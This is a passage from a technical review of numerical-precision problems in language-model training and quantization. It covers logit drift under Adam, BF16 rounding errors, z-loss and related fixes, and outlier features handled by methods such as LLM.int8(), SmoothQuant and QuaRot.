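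They also proposed rounding error as an explanation, four years before anyone tested it on the LM head. Suppose ten experts have logits of 128 and an eleventh has 128.5. The eleventh should get a probability of 0.142. But BF16 values in this range are 1 apart, so 128.5 rounds to 128 and the probability falls to 0.091, the same as the others.

Rounding can also change which experts process a token. The team's router used the second-best expert only if its probability was at least a fifth of the best expert's. With logits of 130 and 128.4, the ratio is 0.202, so the token goes to both experts. Rounding 128.4 to 128 lowers the ratio to 0.135, so the token goes only to the best expert.

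Zoph and colleagues preferred a penalty to clipping the logits because clipping happens after the rounding error has occurred. The penalty trains the router to produce small logits, which have smaller rounding errors in BF16. Computing the router's softmax in FP32 had not been enough to make their largest models reliable.

### Reproducing the drift in small models

Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the output-logit problem by training small models at high learning rates, as they had done for attention logits. They kept QK-norm on, so attention logits couldn't be the cause. In a model with 2.4 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits became very negative and the loss diverged towards the end of training.

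Without weight decay, the failure occurred at every model size tested. Adding z-loss with PaLM's coefficient fixed it. Weight decay also helped, at least in the larger models.

Weight decay should limit a steady drift. Without weight decay, a weight that moves by $\delta$ in the same direction at each step moves by $100{,}000\,\delta$ over 100,000 steps. If weight decay also removes a fraction 0.0001 of the weight at every step, the weight stops growing once the two effects balance, at $\delta/0.0001 = 10{,}000\,\delta$, which is ten times smaller.

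Some evidence also comes from outside language modelling. *Purrception* (2025) describes an image generator that predicts discrete codes with a softmax. Its larger versions became unstable late in training, while a comparable method that uses squared error instead of a softmax did not. Adding z-loss kept the loss from diverging.

### Why should a common shift matter?

These results are puzzling because adding the same constant to every output logit changes neither the probabilities nor the loss. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) shows that it doesn't change the ordinary gradients either.

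Each row $e_i$ of the LM head is the output embedding of one token, and the logit $y_i$ is the dot product of $e_i$ with the final hidden state $h$. The gradient for $e_i$ is $(p_i - t_i)\,h$, which depends only on the probabilities and the hidden state. The gradient passed back to the rest of the network is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h} = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)\,e_i$$

Adding a vector $a$ to every output embedding shifts all the logits by the same amount, $\langle a, h\rangle$. The gradient with respect to $h$ doesn't change, because the added term, $a\sum_i(p_i - t_i)$, is zero. With exact arithmetic and no weight decay, the rest of the model would therefore train exactly as before.

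An explanation has to cover both why the logits drift together and why that drift, which should be harmless, can ruin a training run.

### How Adam moves the average logit

The drift occurs because Adam divides by the second moment. If the three tokens have probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the second is the actual next token, the values of $p_i - t_i$ are 0.665, −0.755 and 0.090, which add up to zero. If one entry of the hidden state is 1, these values are also the gradients for the matching entry in each output embedding.

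Plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the three entries by −0.0665, +0.0755 and −0.0090. These changes add up to zero, so the average embedding does not change. Momentum also leaves the average unchanged, because an average of gradients that each add up to zero also adds up to zero.

Adam divides each entry's update by the recent size of that entry's gradient. If these gradients were steady, Adam would lower the entries for both wrong tokens by 0.1 and raise the entry for the right token by 0.1, so the average entry would fall by about 0.033 in one step. Real gradients fluctuate, so the imbalance is less extreme. But a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of wrong tokens for every right one, and Adam enlarges the updates for rare tokens the most because their second moments are small. This fits the very negative logits that Wortsman and colleagues observed.

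Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, connect the embeddings to the logits. If $\mu$ is the average output embedding over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the average logit is

$$\bar{y} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}\langle e_i, h\rangle = \langle \mu, h\rangle$$

A drift in the average embedding therefore directly causes a drift in the average logit. A higher learning rate makes each step of the drift larger, and a longer run gives it more steps to accumulate. When Chen and colleagues trained models with 28 million parameters on 4, 8, 12 and 16 billion tokens, the logits grew larger in longer runs, and the shorter runs ended before serious problems appeared.

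### What rounding does to shifted logits

Rounding explains why the drift is harmful. BF16 values between 256 and 512 are 2 apart, so the format cannot represent 257. That number is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule rounds it to 256. Shifting the three logits by 256 therefore has the following effect.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 2 | 1 | 0 |
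| Probabilities | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Logits shifted by 256 | 258 | 257 | 256 |
| Shifted logits in BF16 | 258 | 256 | 256 |
| Probabilities after rounding | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Before rounding, the model gives the second token almost three times the probability of the third, and rounding makes the two equally likely. If the second token is the correct next token, the loss rises from 1.41 to 2.24, and the gradient contains the same error.

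Subtracting the largest logit first, as softmax programs do, doesn't recover a difference already lost to rounding. It only turns the rounded logits 258, 256 and 256 into 0, −2 and −2. Converting the rounded logits to FP32 doesn't recover the difference either.

Chen and colleagues therefore suggest tracking the ratio of the average logit to the spread of the logits. Rounding error depends on the size of the logits, but the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. In the example, the average is 1.2 times the standard deviation before the shift and about 315 times after it. In their training runs, the error relative to the spread rose with this ratio.

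### Testing the explanation at three precisions

If rounding causes the failures, a more precise LM head should prevent them even when the logits keep growing. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 28-million-parameter models, all of which used QK-norm. They trained the models without weight decay on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size.

They varied only the precision of the LM head. The FP32 version stored and multiplied the head's weights in 32 bits. The mixed version, which is standard for large models, stored the weights in 32 bits but multiplied them in BF16. The pure BF16 version also stored the head's weights and optimizer state in 16 bits. They counted a run as failed if three consecutive evaluations in the second half of training were at least 0.01 worse than the best so far. The table gives the number of failures among five random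 seeds, with a dash where no runs were reported.

| Precision of the LM head | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.003 | Rate 0.01 | Rate 0.03 | Rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | – | – | – | – | 0 of 5 |
| Mixed | – | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Pure BF16 | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

At a learning rate of 0.1, the output logits grew in the FP32 runs too, but none of those runs failed. This is the study's most persuasive result because it shows that logits can grow without causing a run to fail. Mixed precision is a better comparison for FP32 than pure BF16 is, because pure BF16 stores weights in 16 bits, which can also round away small updates.

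The team also measured the error directly. At regular intervals, it recomputed the logits in FP32 from the same hidden states and compared them with the BF16 logits the model was using. The typical difference grew by orders of magnitude before each failure. With z-loss, it stayed small in all five seeds.

The main limitation is the high learning rate. Under mixed precision, the failures began only at 0.03, more than 100 times the peak rate DeepSeek used for its smaller V4 model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not fully transfer to larger models at normal settings. They also turned off weight decay, which delayed the failures in preliminary tests. But production runs last much longer, which gives a slow drift more time to build up.

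In a second set of runs, the team trained models with 404 million parameters on 96 billion tokens, using the seven learning rates from Wortsman and colleagues' study. Two of these runs had nearly identical loss curves for most of training. Then the loss began to rise in the run with the higher learning rate and never recovered, while that run's output logits grew faster and faster. The team calls this slow divergence a "time-bomb spike" because the run has already used most of its compute before anything looks wrong.

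### Sudden spikes in the output logits

Chen and colleagues also studied sudden spikes, which they could produce reliably in models whose RMSNorm layers had no learned gains. When they added the gains and changed nothing else, the spikes disappeared in all five pairs of runs. This seems to conflict with ST-MoE, where removing the gains was associated with better stability. But the ST-MoE result came from only three runs, all stable, in a very different model, so it's weak evidence for a general rule.

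One extreme spike occurred in a model with 162 million parameters, on a text that ended in "Command". The next token was "ery", which completes "Commandery", but the model gave the unrelated token "ible" a logit of 782. The loss on this prediction was 610. When the team replaced "Command" with a comma and kept the same target, the loss fell to 12.7.

A few such predictions accounted for most of each spike. Ignoring as few as 0.2% of tokens removed the visible spikes, but the model then learned less well. Skipping a whole batch and restoring the earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike. PaLM's replay test had already suggested that batches alone don't cause spikes, and these experiments show that skipping batches doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem.

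### Penalize, cap, center or change the optimizer

z-loss is one of several ways to control output logits. Google's open model Gemma 2 used soft-capping, with the same function that can bound attention logits and a cap of 30. The cap makes the ordinary loss sensitive to a common shift. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 pass through almost unchanged, but logits of 32, 31 and 30 become about 23.6, 23.3 and 22.8. The gaps shrink from 1 to about 0.4, which changes the probabilities, so training has a reason to keep the logits small.

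Stollenwerk and colleagues propose centering, which subtracts the average output embedding from each token's embedding after every update. This makes the average logit zero for any hidden state without changing the probabilities, and there is no coefficient to tune. They argue that centering removes the cause of the drift, whereas z-loss and soft-capping treat a symptom. In their measurements, the average embedding still grew under z-loss at high learning rates.

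The comparison covered five model sizes from 16 to 221 million parameters, again at seven learning rates. At the best learning rate, all the methods and the version with no fix reached practically the same loss, between 3.04 and 3.05 for the largest model. They differed in learning-rate sensitivity, which for that model was 0.412 with no fix, 0.109 with z-loss, 0.073 with soft-capping and 0.061 with centering. Some runs with z-loss still diverged at the highest learning rates. The best coefficient for z-loss also seemed to be larger than the usual 0.0001, so part of its disadvantage may come from a poor default.

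Another option is to change the optimizer. *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) alters Adam's second moment so that the embeddings don't all shift together. This kept the average embedding close to the origin and improved the loss in small experiments with enough data. In larger models, the loss was worse with the standard amount of data and better with four times as much.

Chen and colleagues went further and replaced Adam in the LM head with stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which preserves the zero sum. They kept AdamW for the rest of the network. The head needed a momentum coefficient of 0.99 instead of the usual 0.9. The table compares the final loss of the 404-million-parameter model in the setting without learned gains. An untrained model with this vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8.

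| Treatment of the LM head | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.175 | Rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 3.295 | 11.125 | 28.241 |
| AdamW with z-loss | 3.161 | 3.249 | 6.588 |
| AdamW with centering | 3.172 | 3.231 | 7.115 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.186 | 3.173 | 3.167 |

Gradient descent was the only method that stayed stable at every learning rate, though z-loss and centering did slightly better at the lowest. Part of gradient descent's advantage came from tuning, since raising AdamW's momentum coefficient for the head to 0.99 closed much of the gap in the long runs. Those models still failed at the highest learning rate, however. Gradient descent learned noticeably more slowly when the head used pure BF16.

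Something other than the common drift probably contributes to the sudden spikes. The team tried subtracting the average over the hidden dimensions from each token's update. This doesn't restore the zero sum across the vocabulary, yet it gave the lowest average loss of all the methods at 162 million parameters and a learning rate of 0.15. At 404 million parameters, it failed in some runs.

These small experiments suggest that z-loss mostly widens the range of workable learning rates. Recent results from Marin, an open language model development project, suggest that it can matter more. According to Chen and colleagues, removing z-loss from Marin's latest recipe while keeping everything else substantially degraded the results. The recipe's optimizer holds the size of the weights constant, so unlimited weight growth probably doesn't explain the degradation if the optimizer also covers the LM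 head. The two findings may still be compatible, because an ablation that removes only z-loss doesn't retune the learning rate.

### Other gradients that should add up to zero

Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found a fault in the standard programs for computing the loss. As in the LM head, a sum that should be zero comes out nonzero. The fault in the loss appears when a model is very confident and correct.

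Consider a case where the logits are 9, −9 and −9, and the first token is correct. Subtracting the largest logit makes the softmax denominator $1 + 2e^{-18}$. The second term is about 0.00000003, too small to change 1 in FP32, so the sum rounds to exactly 1. The correct token then gets a probability of exactly 1 and a gradient of zero. But the program computes the gradients for the wrong tokens separately, and those remain positive, so the gradients no longer sum to zero. Training keeps lowering the wrong tokens' logits without raising the correct token's logit.

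In FP32, this happens once the right token's logit exceeds the combined score of the others by about 16.6. In BF16, a margin of 5.5 is enough, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.6%. The fix is to leave the 1 out of the sum and compute $\log(1+x)$ with a standard function that is accurate for small $x$. *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026) reports that one version of this fix can still produce invalid gradients for logits around $10^{308}$, and suggests a small change to the formula.

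Barron and colleagues connect the fault to spikes in small networks that learn modular arithmetic. Adam's second moment decays once a network has memorized its training examples, so when a few examples slip back below the margin, their gradients produce a very large update. In one task, such a spike cut accuracy on new examples from 61% to 23%, while a network with the corrected loss went on to reach 85%.

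Chen and colleagues tested the corrected loss in their 28-million-parameter language models, and the results complicate their explanation. With a pure BF16 head, the correction delayed divergence, but all five seeds still diverged. With mixed precision, which most large models use, none of the five diverged, even though the output logits and their rounding error kept growing. Rounded logits alone were therefore not enough to make a mixed-precision run of this length diverge. Divergence seems to have also required the faulty loss calculation, or at least more time.

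Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) found a similar fault in attention, which they describe in *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*. They trained a 450-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens with FlashAttention-3, a recent version of the attention program. Training looked healthy for the first 25 billion tokens. The gradient norm then grew a thousandfold, and the final loss was 0.2 higher than in an otherwise identical run that computed attention in FP32.

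The problem came from two of the model's 24 layers. When the researchers froze the model and recomputed only the backward pass of those two layers in FP32, the gradient norm fell by a factor of more than 100, which showed that nearly all of the gradient had been numerical error.

They traced part of the error to a known rounding shortcut in the forward pass. Removing it kept training stable, but the error in the affected layers' query gradients was still larger than the gradients themselves. The rest of the error came from rounding in another sum. For each query, the gradients of the attention logits should sum to zero, so that only the differences between keys affect the query gradient. Rounding these logit gradients to BF16 leaves a small remainder, which is multiplied by the average key.

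The researchers constructed a case with four keys whose first entries are all 65,536. Since the keys don't differ in that entry, the matching entry of the query's gradient should be zero. The four logit gradients are 1.0029, −1, −0.0029 and 0. BF16 rounds the first to 1, so the four sum to −0.0029. Multiplying this sum by 65,536 and by the attention scale of 1/8 gives −24 instead of zero.

Their fix, GProj, measures the remainder after rounding and subtracts its effect. It cut the typical error in the query gradients from 219% to 0.34%, and training with it reached the same final loss as FP32 attention. It added 4.7% to the training time.

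With only the forward pass repaired, typical attention logits in the two layers reached about 39,000 and 49,000, but they stayed below 10 with GProj or FP32 attention. The GProj runs differed from those with only the forward repair just in the backward pass, so rounding error must have driven the growth. It may also have contributed to the large attention logits in earlier BF16 runs, but the team tested only one model size and one attention program.

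## Outlier features and 8-bit quantization

Rounding error also limits how far engineers can compress a trained model. Storing a model in 8 bits per weight instead of 16 roughly halves the memory it needs, but in 2022 the usual 8-bit methods failed on large language models, though they worked on small ones. Dettmers and colleagues traced the failure to outlier features, a handful of hidden dimensions whose values are far larger than the rest across most tokens and layers. Their method, LLM.int8(), treats those dimensions separately and, unlike QK-norm or z-loss, does not change training.

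### How one large value spoils a row

With absmax quantization, the largest magnitude in a block sets the scale for every value in it. The table shows how the program quantizes a row with the entries 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 60. At the end, the program converts the quantized values back by dividing them by the scaling factor.

| Step | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 60 |
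| Multiplied by 127/60 | 1.06 | −0.64 | 1.69 | 127 |
| Rounded | 1 | −1 | 2 | 127 |
| Recovered | 0.47 | −0.47 | 0.94 | 60 |
| Recovered if the row had no 60 | 0.498 | −0.302 | 0.8 | – |

The 60 comes back perfectly, but the −0.3 comes back more than 50% too large. Without the 60, every error is below 1%.

These errors carry over into matrix multiplication. Suppose we multiply the row by a column of weights 0.2, 0.4, −0.1 and 0.05. In exact arithmetic, the first three entries contribute −0.10 to the dot product and the 60 contributes 3. After rounding the row, the first three contribute −0.19, nearly twice the correct amount.

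A finer set of scales confines the damage. Vector-wise quantization gives each row of the hidden-state matrix its own factor $c_x$ and each column of the weight matrix its own factor $c_w$. If $\hat{x}_h$ and $\hat{w}_h$ are the rounded integers, the dot product of a row and a column is approximately

$$\frac{1}{c_x c_w}\sum_h \hat{x}_h \hat{w}_h$$

The hardware adds up the integer products, and the program divides once at the end. A large value at one token then reduces precision only in that token's row.

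This scheme fails on outlier features because each one fills a column of the hidden-state matrix with large values, so nearly every token's row contains one and gets a coarse scale. Giving each column its own factor would help, but the factors would then differ across the terms of each sum, and a single division at the end couldn't remove them.

### Finding the outlier features

Dettmers and colleagues examined ten language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if it had values of magnitude 6 or more in at least a quarter of the layers and at least 6% of token positions.

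They chose all three thresholds by observation. Quantization no longer reduced quality once they treated every value of magnitude 6 or more specially. They set the other two so that only one dimension would qualify in their smallest model, where the next most common candidate appeared in only one layer.

No model had more than seven outlier features. A 6.7-billion-parameter model produced about 150,000 outlier values on a 2,048-token text, all in the same six dimensions. Values in ordinary dimensions mostly stayed between −3.5 and 3.5, while the outliers were 3 to 20 times as large as the largest ordinary values.

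To test whether the model needed this small group of dimensions, the researchers set the outlier features to zero and ran the altered hidden states through the rest of the model. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the loss (lower is better), rose by 600% to 1,000%. For a model that starts at 12.45, that would mean a perplexity between about 87 and 137. Zeroing seven random dimensions instead raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

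In a separate test, the team zeroed the outlier features just before each layer computed its queries, keys and values, treating each layer independently so that errors couldn't build up. This reduced the largest attention weight for a token from about 40% on average to about 20%. Zeroing random dimensions instead reduced it by at most 0.3 percentage points.

The comparison with random dimensions makes this a good ablation, but random dimensions hold much smaller values, so zeroing them is a smaller change. The result shows that a trained model depends heavily on these few dimensions, but not what they represent or whether a model trained differently would need them.

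### Multiplying in two precisions

LLM.int8() combines vector-wise quantization with what its developers call mixed-precision decomposition. Before each matrix multiplication, the program looks for columns of the hidden states that contain any magnitude above 6. It multiplies those columns by the matching rows of the weight matrix in 16 bits, multiplies everything else in 8 bits, and adds the two results:

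$$\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W} \approx \sum_{h\in O}\mathbf{X}^h_{16}\mathbf{W}^h_{16} \;+\; \mathbf{S}\cdot\sum_{h\notin O}\mathbf{X}^h_{8}\mathbf{W}^h_{8}$$

Here $O$ is the set of outlier columns, the subscripts give the number of bits, and $\mathbf{S}$ undoes the scaling. In the four-entry example, the program computes 60 × 0.05 = 3 in 16 bits. The other three entries now have their own finer scale and contribute −0.101, close to the exact −0.100.

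The program checks the hidden states for outlier dimensions each time, so it needs no list prepared in advance. Its rule is looser than the one used in the analysis, because a single value above 6 puts a column in the 16-bit group. More than 99.9% of the values still go through the 8-bit multiplication.

Dettmers and colleagues compared the method with simpler ones on models Meta trained with its Fairseq software. The table gives perplexity on C4 web text.

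| Method | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision (32-bit) | 25.65 | 15.91 | 14.43 | 13.30 | 12.45 |
| Absmax, one scale per matrix | 87.76 | 16.55 | 15.11 | 14.59 | 19.08 |
| Absmax, vector-wise | 35.84 | 16.82 | 14.98 | 14.13 | 16.48 |
| Zeropoint, vector-wise | 25.72 | 15.94 | 14.36 | 13.38 | 13.47 |
| LLM.int8() with absmax | 25.83 | 15.93 | 14.44 | 13.24 | 12.45 |

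With plain absmax quantization, the 13-billion-parameter model performed worse than a model a tenth of its size. LLM.int8() matched full precision at 13 billion parameters and came within about 1% of it at every other size.

Zeropoint quantization shifts the values so that the range from smallest to largest fills all the available integers. If a row runs from −60 to 3, absmax reserves nearly half its integers for values between 3 and 60 that never occur, and zeropoint doesn't. Zeropoint's strong results fit the team's measurement that almost every outlier feature was either always positive or always negative. Once the decomposition removed the outlier columns, zeropoint no longer had an advantage, so the remaining values were probably symmetric.

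### What the method saved

LLM.int8() cut the memory needed for BLOOM-176B, an open multilingual model, by a factor of 1.96. The model's 176 billion parameters take up about 352 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the saving brings it down to about 180 gigabytes. That just fits on a server with eight 24-gigabyte consumer graphics cards. The largest comparable model that such a server could run in 16 bits was Meta's OPT-66B.

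LLM.int8() is faster than 16-bit arithmetic only when the matrices are large, because finding outliers, rounding and converting back takes extra time. In one feed-forward layer, it ran at 0.14 times the speed of 16-bit arithmetic for the smallest model size, 0.86 times at 6.7 billion parameters and 1.81 times at 175 billion. On eight data-centre GPUs, BLOOM-176B took 253 milliseconds to generate each token with LLM.int8() and 239 with 16-bit arithmetic. The 8-bit version could also run on three of those GPUs, at 247 milliseconds per token.

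The method applies only to inference, and only to multiplications that involve weights, so the attention computation itself stays in 16 bits. In a first attempt at 8-bit training, quantizing attention as well raised the perplexity of a 209-million-parameter model from 16.74 to 24.33, even with 2% of the dimensions kept in higher precision.

### Does size cause outliers?

Dettmers and colleagues reported a phase shift at around 6.7 billion parameters. Between 6 and 6.7 billion, the share of layers with outlier features jumped to 100%, and the share of affected token positions rose from at most about a third to about three quarters. Quantization began to fail at the same size. They also suggested that outliers might make ordinary 16-bit training unstable in larger models. The FP16 format can hold numbers only up to about 65,500, and a dot product exceeds that after adding 19 products of 60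 × 60.

The paper's data give reasons to doubt that size alone is responsible. The table shows seven of the ten models, and its last column gives the median magnitude of each model's most common outlier feature.

| Model | Perplexity | Layers affected | Positions affected | Median magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairseq 125M | 25.7 | 25% | 22% | 23 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 21.0 | 41% | 35% | 9 |
| Fairseq 1.3B | 15.9 | 64% | 47% | 21 |
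| Fairseq 2.7B | 14.4 | 52% | 18% | 16 |
| GPT-J 6B | 13.8 | 62% | 28% | 17 |
| Fairseq 6.7B | 13.3 | 100% | 75% | 40 |
| Fairseq 13B | 12.5 | 100% | 73% | 58 |

The window between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters comes from comparing EleutherAI's GPT-J with a model from Meta's Fairseq family. The next smaller Fairseq model has 2.7 billion parameters, so within that family the change could occur anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion. The smallest Fairseq model also had larger outliers than a GPT-2 model with twelve times as many parameters, so differences in how the two families were built or trained must matter too.

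The researchers qualified the claim after plotting the same figures against perplexity instead of size. They saw a smooth exponential trend and concluded that nothing about the emergence was sudden. That conclusion is probably too strong, since the share of affected layers still jumps from 62% to 100% between perplexities of 13.8 and 13.3. But the number of outlier features did rise steadily from one to seven as perplexity fell, while it had no steady relationship with size. Perplexity also depends on the amount and quality of the training data, so the researchers treated size as one factor among many.

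Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues at the AI company Cohere tested the alternative in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* (2023). They kept the architecture fixed and varied weight decay, gradient clipping, dropout and the 16-bit format. They trained each 6-billion-parameter variant from scratch for up to 75,000 steps, quantized weights and activations to 8 bits with simple vector-wise absmax, and compared average scores on eight tasks.

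Stronger weight decay reduced the drop in scores caused by quantization. Without gradient clipping, the drop was 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001 and 0.09% with a weight decay of 0.1. Clipping the gradient at a norm of 1 eliminated the drop even with weak weight decay. Training in BF16 instead of FP16 also helped. With a weight decay of 0.01, quantization lowered the FP16 model's average score from 64.9 to 63.9 and slightly raised the BF16 model's, from 65.4 to 65.9. In one representative layer, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large in an FP16 model as in its BF16 counterpart.

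The team then used the best settings (strong weight decay, clipping, no dropout and BF16) to train models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest scored 77.3 before quantization and 77.4 after. OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, lost about 42% on a similar set of tasks under simple 8-bit quantization. The 52-billion-parameter model shows that large models don't always develop outliers that ruin 8-bit quantization.

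The evidence on individual settings is weaker. A quantized model shouldn't be better than the original, so the small improvements suggest that differences of around half a percent are noise. None of the 6-billion-parameter variants lost close to 42%, so the experiments don't show which choice made OPT so sensitive to quantization. FP16 is a plausible cause, since OPT used it while BLOOM, which is easier to quantize, used BF16. But the two models differ in many other ways.

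The problem still seems easier to trigger in larger models. Ahmadian and colleagues first tested models with 410 million parameters, saw hardly any loss from quantization, and had to move to 6 billion parameters to see differences between the settings.

Longer training also seems to make outliers worse. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the loss from quantization grew with the number of training steps. *S2D* (2026) compared CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2, three image models with the same architecture, and found larger outliers in the models with more pre-training. The three models also differ in their training methods, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the original finding that outliers follow perplexity more closely than model size.

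Ahmadian and colleagues applied the original definition to all their 6-billion-parameter variants and fully trained models and found no outlier features. After corresponding with the original team, they lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2 so that one dimension qualified in their smallest fully trained model. Among the larger models, only the FP16 variant with weak weight decay then had any outlier features. That variant also lost the most from quantization, 1.73%. But another variant lost 1.36% and had no outlier features, so the count was a poor predictor of how much quantization would degrade a model.

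### Moving outliers into the weights

Treating a few columns in 16 bits is awkward for hardware designed to do one kind of multiplication very fast. SmoothQuant (Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues, 2022) keeps everything in 8 bits by making the outliers smaller. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (Dong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the method as using the fact that activations have more outlier channels than weights to move some of the quantization difficulty from activations to weights.

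If the program divides a column of the hidden states by some factor and multiplies the matching row of weights by the same factor, the exact product stays the same:

$$\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W} = \left(\mathbf{X}\,\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{s})^{-1}\right)\left(\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{s})\,\mathbf{W}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf{s})$ is a diagonal matrix with one factor per hidden dimension. With a factor of 20 for the fourth dimension in the earlier example, the 60 becomes 3 and its weight rises from 0.05 to 1. The first three values of the row are now 0.496, −0.307 and 0.803 after dequantization. The weights are quantized less precisely, because the largest value in their column has gone from 0.4 to 1 and the gaps between representable weights are 2.5 times as wide.

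Multiplying the scaling factors into the weights beforehand also solves the problem that stopped vector-wise quantization, which is that a separate factor for each hidden dimension can't be factored out of the sum afterward. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that the method relies on the weights still quantizing well after they absorb the extra range.

Quantization is much coarser with 4 bits. The largest integer in a symmetric 4-bit scheme is 7, so the smoothed row of 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and 3 would come back as 0.43, −0.43, 0.86 and 3. These errors are about as bad as those for the original row in 8 bits.

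### Rotating outliers away

Another family of methods spreads each outlier over many dimensions. QuaRot, by Ashkboos and colleagues (2024), does this with a rotation, a matrix $\mathbf{R}$ that changes the direction of a vector but not its length. The transpose of a rotation undoes it, so rotating the hidden states and applying the reverse rotation to the weights again leaves the exact product unchanged:

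$$\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W} = (\mathbf{X}\mathbf{R})(\mathbf{R}^\top\mathbf{W})$$

A Hadamard matrix is a convenient choice because all its entries have the same magnitude. In four dimensions, each new entry is half the sum of the old entries, with a different pattern of plus and minus signs for each. The row 0.5, −0.3, 0.8, 60 becomes 30.5, −29.2, −30.3, 30.0. The largest magnitude falls from 60 to 30.5, which roughly halves the gap between representable values.

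The benefit grows with the number of dimensions. In a 4,096-dimensional vector, a Hadamard rotation spreads a single value of 60 across all dimensions, contributing 60/64, or about 0.94, to each. That is no larger than many ordinary values. Six such outliers could still add up to 5.6 in some dimensions, but this is much easier to quantize than six values of 60.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* that random rotations spread outliers in both activations and weights without changing the architecture. Random rotations also don't require knowing which dimensions contain the outliers. SpinQuant, a method by Zechun Liu and colleagues, learns the rotations instead of drawing them at random.

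Rotation hasn't made 4-bit inference reliable, according to *OffQ* (2026). Activations still vary a lot after the best rotations, which leads to large errors when weights, activations and stored keys and values all have only 4 bits. *OffQ* uses a special Hadamard rotation that turns outliers into an offset shared by a group of values, which a zero-point scheme can subtract. As a rough illustration, subtracting a shared offset of 30.25 from the entries 30.5 and 30.0 in the rotated row above leaves only 0.25 and −0.25.

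### Training models without outliers

If outliers come from training choices, engineers could try to prevent them instead of repairing the finished model. Researchers in this area usually measure outliers with excess kurtosis, a summary statistic for how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values:

$$\kappa = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(x-\mu)^4\right]}{\sigma^4} - 3$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of zero, while a vector with 4,095 entries of magnitude 1 and one entry of 60 has an excess kurtosis of about 890.

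It is strange that outliers sit in particular dimensions. Most operations on the hidden state are matrix multiplications, which would give equivalent results if the hidden state were rotated and the matrices adjusted to match. An extreme value could therefore just as well be spread across many dimensions, where it would do little harm to quantization.

Adam treats dimensions individually because it scales each weight's update separately. In a forum post on small models trained on simple children's stories, Caples argues that this causes outliers to form in particular dimensions. Outlier channels became more prominent as training with Adam went on, and kurtosis rose with them. RMSNorm's learned gains may also be a cause, since each dimension has its own gain.

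Park and colleagues combined three changes to remove these causes. They replaced Adam with Muon for most of the model. Rotating the gradient of a matrix simply rotates Muon's update in the same way. They also gave each normalization layer a single learned gain $\gamma$ for all dimensions:

$$\mathrm{SSNorm}(\mathbf{x}) = \gamma\,\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert}$$

They had tried fixed scales first, but one choice slowed early training and another made it unstable later on.

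The third change was meant to stop outliers from entering through the embeddings, which the team still trained with Adam because using Muon there would have reduced training speed by another 6%. The team added a learned matrix after the embedding table and another before the LM head. These matrices spread large values over many dimensions, and engineers can merge them into the neighbouring weights after training.

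After training on 100 billion tokens, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Adam had an excess kurtosis of about 1,819, compared with 0.04 for the model with all three changes. In 16 bits, their perplexities were 11.4 and 11.2. With weights, activations and stored keys and values all in 4 bits, the Adam model's perplexity rose to at least 30,000, while that of the model with the changes stayed below 20. The team then trained a model with all three changes on a trillion tokens. In 4 bits, it averaged 35.7 on ten benchmarks, compared with 26.5 for an Adam-trained model, and training took about 2% longer.

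Muon alone did not eliminate the clear outliers in the model, so the team also had to change the normalization and the embeddings. DeepSeek-V4's engineers likewise trained most of the weights with Muon and still had to clamp extreme activations.

The result is persuasive for models of this size, but it doesn't show that Adam alone is enough to cause harmful outliers. Cohere trained its models with AdamW, and they quantized well to 8 bits at 52 billion parameters. Cohere didn't run the harder test of quantizing activations to 4 bits. Its 4-bit experiment quantized only the weights, and the largest model's average score still fell from 77.3 to 73.7.

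A 1.4-billion-parameter model also can't show what happens above the supposed threshold of 6.7 billion. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) modified the transformer layer and trained a 7-billion-parameter model with AdamW. Peak kurtosis stayed below 10, and the loss matched that of a standard model.

*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that outliers are useful in normalization, and that removing them without compensation makes a model worse. One huge entry raises the root mean square that RMSNorm divides by, so a model can use it to shrink all the other entries. If 4,095 entries have magnitude 1 and one has magnitude 1,000, normalization reduces the ordinary entries to about 0.06.

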